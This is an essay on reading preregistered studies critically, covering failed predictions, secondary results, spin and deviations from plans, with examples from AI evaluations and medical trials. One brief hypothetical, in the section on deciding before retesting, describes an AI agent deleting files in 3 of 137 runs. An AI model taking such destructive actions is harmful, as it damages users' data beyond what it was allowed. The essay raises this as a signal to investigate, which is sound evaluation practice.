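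Sion scored the probe on 293 pairs of related graphs and counted a pair as correct only if the probe named the right point in both. The probe was correct on 2.0% of pairs, about the same as guessing. One of the simpler methods, which used only features of the question's text and the model's choice of route, was correct on 19.5%. Sion recorded the verdict as "H1 NOT MET", treated the test set as used up, and did all the later work on other data. The follow-up studies have their own names, H1b and H1c, and Sion labels their findings exploratory.

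H1b showed that the original probe couldn't reliably identify even names printed in the question. The registered prediction, that this probe would beat the simpler methods, had still failed. But the broader idea that the language model holds information about the rejected route had hardly been tested. A better probe scored about 69% on the development data, which was also weak evidence. Only two points were possible answers at that depth, one on each route. A method that identified the point on the chosen route and picked the other scored 82%, so a success on the original task would have been no more informative than the failure.

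For H1c, Sion redesigned the task so that this shortcut no longer worked and added a positive control, which required the probe to pick out the first point on the chosen route from twelve candidates at least 80% of the time. In the first attempt the probe scored 40% on the control, so Sion called the result for the rejected route (48%, where chance is 50%) inconclusive. With more data, the control reached 89%, and the result for the rejected route was 52% (p = 0.18). In another version of the task, the probe scored 70%, but the information it received about the candidate points could have contained clues. Sion reports that figure in the paper but leaves it out of the abstract, where readers could easily have mistaken it for a discovery.

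People often rescue a failed prediction by blaming the instrument. Sion's diagnosis is more believable than most because it didn't lead to a success. But the controls would have been more useful earlier, since the probe was already at chance on the development data. If Sion had registered a gate requiring the probe to read names printed in the question, the study would have stopped before opening the sealed set, and those 4,800 questions would still be available for a better probe. Sion decided against building a second sealed set for H1c because even 600 new families of graphs would have given only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage as small as the one observed.

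### Secondary results in abstracts and headlines

The laboratory trial whose results most forecasters overestimated also had a failed primary prediction and a more encouraging result elsewhere in the data. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Seventy-seven could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The registered primary outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), and the one-sided p-value was 0.759.

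Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the one-sided 95% upper limit for the absolute rise at about 5 percentage points, so the data refute the planned rise of almost 22. The relative effect remains undecided because there were only nine successes in total. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models could have doubled a novice's small chance of success.

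According to the paper, the researchers registered the trial before participants began. After the start, but before they knew who was in which group, they filed a separate analysis plan that replaced the original test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. They also lowered the threshold for success on one core task before unblinding, because they had been able to give participants only small amounts of material. The paper discloses both amendments.

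Success on each of four individual tasks was a secondary outcome, and none of the differences was significant. The closest was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. With four tests, Holm's method would have required a p-value of 0.0125 or less, so even the result among those who attended nearly every session would not have been significant.

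The 1.4 figure comes from a statistical model that the researchers chose afterwards because so few people had completed the tasks. It combines all five tasks and estimates that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, it estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate can be above 1 when the observed ratio is below 1 because the model uses results from individual tasks, and the group with language models did better on most of those. This is a reasonable way to use sparse data, but readers should know that the estimate for the core tasks depends on it.

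The abstract orders these results well, giving the primary result first, then the individual tasks, then the figure of 1.4 with its interval and the label "post-hoc". Its summary is less careful, describing language models as "associated with a modest performance benefit" although the interval includes a substantial loss. The discussion goes further, stating that access "did improve cell culture performance", which the registered comparison did not establish. A more accurate summary would be that the trial rules out the large improvement the researchers had planned for, and that their best estimate for a typical task is a modest benefit, though there may be none.

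In a trial of GPT-4 as an aid to doctors, an exploratory result attracted more attention than the primary one. The trial ran in late 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models, but its reporting is still instructive. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 doctors to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which doctors had access to GPT-4 scored the doctors' reasoning, and this score was the primary outcome. The median was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8, p = 0.60).

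Goh and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points. The reported interval just reaches 8, but a 90% interval, as in the invented study, would end at about 7. By that rule, the data narrowly refute the expected 8-point benefit but do not rule out a benefit of 5 points.

The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone. Its median score was 92%, and it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it (95% interval 2 to 30, p = 0.03). The abstract rightly calls this a "secondary exploratory analysis", because it rests on three runs through six cases, which the statistical model treated as the work of a single participant. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several versions, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting. The abstract's conclusion gives the null result first and then says that GPT-4 alone did better than both groups of doctors,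 but the results section reports a test only against the doctors who worked without it.

The Star's newspaper report on the trial, *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), puts the exploratory result in its headline. Its opening paragraphs are fairer because they first report the primary result, that doctors with the chatbot did "only slightly better" than the others, and then how the chatbot did alone. eWeek, a technology news site, also mentions that the difference between the groups of doctors was not significant before describing the researchers' shock that ChatGPT scored 90%. But someone who saw only The Star's headline would think the trial had set out to compare chatbots with doctors, and would not learn that giving doctors the chatbot made little difference.

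### The cost of rescuing and the cost of dismissing

Dismissing GPT-4's solo result because it was exploratory would also have been a mistake. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a later University of Oxford study in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy on their own. Accuracy fell below 35% when members of the public described the same kinds of problem in conversation with the chatbots. This supports the broader pattern in the trial by Goh and colleagues, that a model can perform well alone and still be of little help to the person using it. The Oxford study involved the public instead of doctors, so it doesn't show that chatbots diagnose better than doctors do.

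A strict rule against secondary results is also harder to justify because researchers sometimes choose the wrong primary outcome. In *Getting it wrong most of the time*, 30 patients and patient representatives and 12 healthcare professionals ranked the outcomes of 44 trials in breast cancer and kidney disease. Together they ranked only 13 of the 46 primary outcomes (28%) as the most important in their trials. The sample was small, and people who evaluate AI may choose better. But if users of the invented tool care more about cost than completion, a developer who follows the plan and ignores the lower cost because the prediction about completion failed will miss the result that matters more to them.

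Making a failed prediction look successful is easy, and readers often can't detect it. *“Spin” in wound care research* examined 132 reports of randomised trials of treatments for leg, foot and pressure ulcers, looking for language that made unsuccessful trials sound successful. In 43 of them, the researchers had not specified a primary outcome. Readers of those reports can't tell whether the main prediction failed, because any of the outcomes could have been the main one.

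When a primary prediction fails, developers can avoid most false findings and still catch most real effects by retesting any secondary signals. Suppose one in four of these signals is real. If developers publish them all as findings, three-quarters of those findings will be false, and if they dismiss them all, they will miss every real effect. If they give each signal a new registered test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, they will keep 80% of the real effects, and about 84% of the signals that pass will be real.

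Sometimes people have to decide before anyone can run that test, and what they should do depends on which mistake would do more harm. If the developers see a possible cost saving, they lose little by waiting. If they see that the agent deleted files in 3 of its 137 runs with the tool and in none without it, they should investigate before releasing the tool, even though the difference isn't statistically significant. In the biology trial, a government worried about dangerous skills should pay attention to the upper end of the interval, a factor of 2.62, even though the primary prediction failed. But a company that wants to advertise its model as a laboratory assistant should wait for a trial that registers the benefit as its primary prediction.

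## Checking a published study against its registration

Suppose the developers of the invented tool report in a paper that, in a preregistered study of 134 tasks, the agent completed significantly more tasks with the tool than without it (p = 0.04). The registration lists 137 tasks. Even an omission this small can make a result significant. If the agent completed the three missing tasks only without the tool, the full totals would be 55 of 137 without it and 66 of 137 with it (p = 0.09). Leaving those tasks out changes the totals to 52 and 66 of 134 (p = 0.04). Readers can notice the omission only if they compare the paper with the registration.

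They can do so in six steps:

1. Find the registration and its date. If the researchers edited it, use the last version from before data collection began.
2. List the purpose of the study and every registered prediction, with its measure, test, threshold and sample size. Copy these from the registration, because the paper's summary may leave some out.
3. Find the reported result for each prediction.
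4. Mark the predictions that are missing from the paper, the results that are new, and the claims whose wording has changed.
5. Read the researchers' list of deviations and check whether it covers every difference already marked.
6. Decide how much weight each claim keeps.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did much of this checking in *COMPare* for 67 clinical trials published in five leading medical journals. They looked first for a protocol dated before the trial began, then for a registry entry, and used the registry's archive to see what an entry contained before later edits. Each trial took them one to seven hours.

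Matching predictions to results is hard when researchers rename outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues know of two outcomes that they wrongly marked as missing, both because the trial report used very different terms from the plan. A new name can also mean that the measure has changed. If the developers registered "task completion" and report "task success", the second phrase might be a synonym or refer to a looser rubric, so a reader has to compare the scoring rules.

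When a study has no registration, the sample-size calculation often shows which outcome the researchers designed it around. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* identified the primary outcome this way for 28 of 51 trials. Readers can also compare the methods section with the results. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* had to do this because the studies it examined reported no registrations or protocols. This comparison can reveal an analysis that the researchers described but didn't report, but not one they removed from both sections.

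### How often papers depart from their plans

In the 67 trials, researchers specified 97 primary outcomes and correctly reported 74 of them (76%). They correctly reported 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes, and added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy. That figure overstates the problem for the main results, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to count. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

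In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the 38 plans behind all the articles that had earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* by November 2017. They couldn't check 11 of the plans, because in four cases it was unclear which document was the final plan and the other seven plans lacked basic details, such as a statistical analysis. Of the other 27 studies, two followed the plan exactly and one disclosed every deviation. The remaining 24 had at least one deviation that the authors hadn't fully disclosed, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or in the rules for excluding data (12).

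Many deviations in psychology are harmless. One team in the sample planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and disclosed it. But Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so they probably missed some deviations. Deviations aren't confined to those early studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* describes a 2023 examination of 459 preregistered studies, in which more than half of the articles omitted or added hypotheses.

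Figures like these change as people repeat them. In *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations, Willroth and Atherton (2024) write that 89% of the 25 studies with deviations did not report all of them. In the original article, the 89% is 24 of all 27 studies. Those 24 are 96% of the 25 studies with deviations.

A paper can also report every registered outcome and still mislead through its emphasis, which medical researchers call spin. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials whose primary outcome was not significant. *“Spin” in wound care research* reports that they found spin in 49 abstracts (68%) and in the main text of 44 papers (61%). More recent reviews give similar figures. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found spin in 31 of 59 such trials from 2019 and 2020 (53%), and the dentistry reviewers found it in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%).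 Reviewers have to judge what counts as spin, so the differences between fields may partly reflect differences between reviewers.

*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* lists the forms of spin that Boutron and colleagues identified. They include treating a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments are equivalent, leading with a significant secondary result, and reporting that patients improved during the trial without comparing them with the control group. A reader can check for all three by finding the primary result before reading the abstract.

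All these rates come from medicine and psychology, and people who evaluate AI may depart from their plans more or less often.

### When the stated purpose has changed

A changed purpose is easy to miss because every number in the paper may be correct. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had repeated one another's new findings, and 86% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers credited this to careful methods, including preregistration.

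Critics who read the plans for the whole project found a different purpose, to test whether effects shrink as researchers repeat a study. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors objected that the researchers had misstated what the project was designed to test and had chosen measures and analyses when they already knew the data. The authors accepted the retraction because they had wrongly described the whole project as preregistered, but they disputed the other concerns.

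The individual experiments were registered, but the claim in the title depended on a comparison across all of them, and that comparison was not registered. A reader who checked only the individual experiments' registrations could have missed the problem.

### How to judge a deviation

Some deviations improve a study. In his textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency*, Lakens gives the example of researchers who didn't foresee that some participants would be too drunk to do the task. Most other researchers would agree that excluding those participants makes the test more severe. He also distinguishes severity from validity, which is how close a conclusion is to the truth. If the registered analysis would give a misleading answer, researchers can be right to replace it with a more valid one, even though the test becomes less severe.

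*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) sorts the reasons for deviating into five groups: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, false assumptions, and the failure of a supporting hypothesis, such as the hypothesis that a measure works. But a good reason doesn't show that the deviation was harmless. In the invented study, "the website was down" is a good reason to drop a task, but the developers might have looked for outages only among the tasks the agent failed with the tool.

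A reader should also ask when the researchers made the change and what they had seen by then. Willroth and Atherton offer five options for the timing: before data collection, during it, after it but before anyone had access to the data, after access but before the planned results were known, and after the results were known. The results can influence a change made after they are known, but not one made before data collection. For the three options in between, their possible influence depends on what the researchers had looked at. Developers who read transcripts during a run may have a good idea which arm is doing better before anyone calculates a p-value.

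Readers usually have to take the researchers' word for when a study's plan changed. *Multi-Stage Registration* criticizes ordinary preregistration for this and proposes registering a study in several stages, so that the timing of a change is on record.

The most useful thing a paper can report is the result with and without the deviation, which shows whether the change favored the prediction. If the developers had reported p = 0.09 for all 137 tasks beside p = 0.04 for 134, readers could have seen that the verdict depended on excluding three tasks. If the prediction had passed both ways, the exclusion would hardly have mattered. When a paper gives only one figure and the margin is narrow, readers should assume that the deviation could have changed the verdict.

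*Preregistration, Severity, and Deviations* (2024) takes a stricter view of changes prompted by the data. Even a well-justified change raises the chance of a false success by an unknown amount, because nobody can tell what the researchers would have done if the data had come out differently. This is a good reason not to describe the new result as having a 5% error rate, but a weaker reason to ignore it, since the new analysis may still be the more accurate one.

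Vague plans are also a problem because developers can make choices later without departing from them. For example, they might register that they will "average the scores" but not how they will treat missing ones. Willroth and Atherton call such choices unregistered steps and ask researchers to list them separately. They also ask researchers to explain how each change might affect a reader's interpretation.

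Researchers have a practical reason to disclose deviations from their registration. Willroth and Atherton asked 170 editors of psychology journals how a deviation would affect their opinion of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with 3 as neutral. Among the 34 who replied, the average was 3.3 if the authors disclosed the deviation and 1.3 if a reviewer discovered it. The editors who replied may care more about preregistration than most.

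### A worked example

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, submitted in August 2026, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 language models grade 977 student essays in Portuguese and 1,400 in English, and compared their scores with human ones. The study is a good one to practise on because he describes it as preregistered and reports several failed predictions.

The weakest part of the registration is its date, because Sunkavalli uploaded the plan to the Open Science Framework on 28 August 2026, after he had collected the data. A hash shows that the uploaded file matches the one he says he froze earlier, but he manages the version control that records the freeze. Outsiders can therefore confirm what the plan contained but not when he wrote it. He discloses both the late upload and his control of the record.

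A table in the paper gives the status and outcome of every hypothesis. A judge's severity is how harshly it grades, and halo is the tendency to let a general impression of an essay influence the separate scores for, say, grammar and argument.

| Hypothesis | Status | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| H1: Judges differ in severity | Confirmatory | Supported. The harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale |
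| H2: Severity affects the ranking of judges | Descriptive after an amendment | Reported through H2b |
| H2b: Correcting for severity reverses rankings more than chance would | Confirmatory | Not supported. The largest reversal was 0.029, and 0.107 was needed |
| H3: Judges show more halo than trained human graders | Confirmatory | Passed narrowly, then reversed by an unregistered check |
| H4: A judge's severity differs between the two essay collections | Exploratory after the amendment | 5 of 11 judges flagged |
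| H5a: A judge's repeated scores are consistent | Confirmatory | Supported at the randomness setting used |
| H5b: Judges are as accurate as a second trained grader | Confirmatory | Not supported. The best judge did better on one of four sets of English essays |
| H6: A new model version changes severity but not agreement with humans | Confirmatory | Refuted. Agreement changed in four of five comparisons |

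Of the six confirmatory hypotheses, two succeeded, three failed and one is in dispute. The abstract mentions "two" nulls, H2b and H6. It also reports that the judges fell short of human accuracy, but doesn't identify this as a third failed prediction, H5b, so a reader counting failures from the abstract would miss it.

The two null results also mean different things. Sunkavalli estimates that the test of H2b could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11, so smaller ones remain possible. The data contradict H6, because agreement with human scores clearly changed in four comparisons, though the fifth was inconclusive.

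H6 predicted that new versions would change severity silently. After H6 as a whole failed, Sunkavalli concluded that the changes are "loud". That word was chosen after the results, but the plan included the severity test and its threshold, and all five comparisons passed. The finding that new versions change severity therefore keeps most of its credibility.

The main deviations and unregistered steps are easier to judge side by side:

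| Change | When he made it | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| H2 became descriptive and H4 exploratory | After a pilot of 30 essays, before any statistic on the main data | Unknown at the time |
| New human baseline for halo, because he couldn't verify the published figures | Before he calculated any judge's halo | Unknown at the time |
| No English scores for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4 | During the study, when the provider withdrew access | Outside his control, and he reports the version comparisons with and without it |
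| H5b had to hold on most of the four essay sets | After the results, because the plan gave no number | Made his own prediction fail |
| New comparison of halo on the same essays | After H3 had passed | Turned a success into an open question |

The amendment looks harmless, because Sunkavalli made it in response to independent reviewers who had criticised the plan without seeing any results. He says he made the change before the English essays were scored, but he doesn't say the same about the Portuguese essays. He may already have had some of the Portuguese scores, and if so, readers are relying on his statement that he had calculated nothing from them.

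His list of deviations omits entries that he classes as operational, such as licensing and infrastructure. The entry numbers he gives for these omissions include two that he does list, one of which is the halo check. This is probably a slip, but a careful reviewer would look through the full log, which he has released.

About 12% of the 110,571 requests to the judges were for work added after registration, which Sunkavalli labels exploratory in the text. The advice for teachers, at the front of the paper, is less clear about what was registered. One note, labeled "confirmatory + tested remedy", recommends adjusting a judge's scores with 30 to 100 essays that people have graded. That label combines a registered finding, the difference in severity, with a test of the remedy that was not registered.

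The uncertain date matters most for H3, which passed by a very small margin. It matters less for the 219-point gap between judges, which would be convincing without any registration. It also matters less for the three failed predictions, because someone who wrote the plan to fit the data would be unlikely to include them.

### Late checks on successes and failures

For H3, Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation among a judge's separate scores after removing the differences that the essays explain. The judges averaged 0.264 and the human graders 0.148, a gap of 0.116, and the plan required a gap of more than 0.10. But the judges had graded Portuguese essays on five criteria, while the human figure came from English essays graded on different criteria.

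After an independent reviewer pointed this out, Sunkavalli had the judges grade the English essays by the human graders' criteria. In one set, halo was 0.19 for the typical judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human graders. In the other, it was 0.37 for the typical judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. No judge in either set exceeded the higher of the two human figures. Sunkavalli admits that he ordered this check only after H3 had passed, and that "a clean H3 failure might not have prompted it".

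Most readers would object if he had used a late check to turn a failure into a success. One argument for treating the two cases differently is that turning failures into successes adds false successes. In the invented study, a useless tool passes the test 5% of the time. If the developers use a later analysis to turn one in ten failures into passes, that rate rises to 14.5%. If they instead withdraw one in ten passes, it falls to 4.5%, although their chance of detecting the predicted improvement also falls, from 80% to 72%. Researchers also usually want their predictions to succeed, so they have less reason to search for an analysis that turns a success into a failure.

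That second reason doesn't always apply. In a safety evaluation, the registered prediction may be that a model will help people do something dangerous. The company that sells the model would then welcome a late check that weakened the finding, and withdrawing a true finding could do more harm than accepting a false one. Critics can also search selectively, just as researchers can, by running checks until one fails. If a real effect has a 10% chance of failing any one robustness check, it will fail at least one of ten independent checks 65% of the time.

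A late check should therefore count against a success if it repairs a fault that readers can see in the design and they know how many other checks the researchers tried. The halo check meets the first condition, because comparing two languages and two sets of criteria was a weakness whatever the result. Even then, the check can only reopen the question. To show that judges have less halo than people, Sunkavalli would need to predict that result and test it on new data. Similarly, a late check on a failed prediction can show that the prediction was hardly tested, as with Sion's probe, but not that it was right.

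The halo scores also depend too much on the method of analysis for the reversal to be accepted as a finding. The same human graders scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when he analysed them together with the judges. A measure that varies this much can't establish a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in either direction. Sunkavalli tells readers to treat the second comparison as the "estimate of record", but he also calls the question unresolved, which is more accurate. A new study could resolve it by registering the essays, the criteria, the method of analysis and whether the average judge or every judge has to exceed the human graders.
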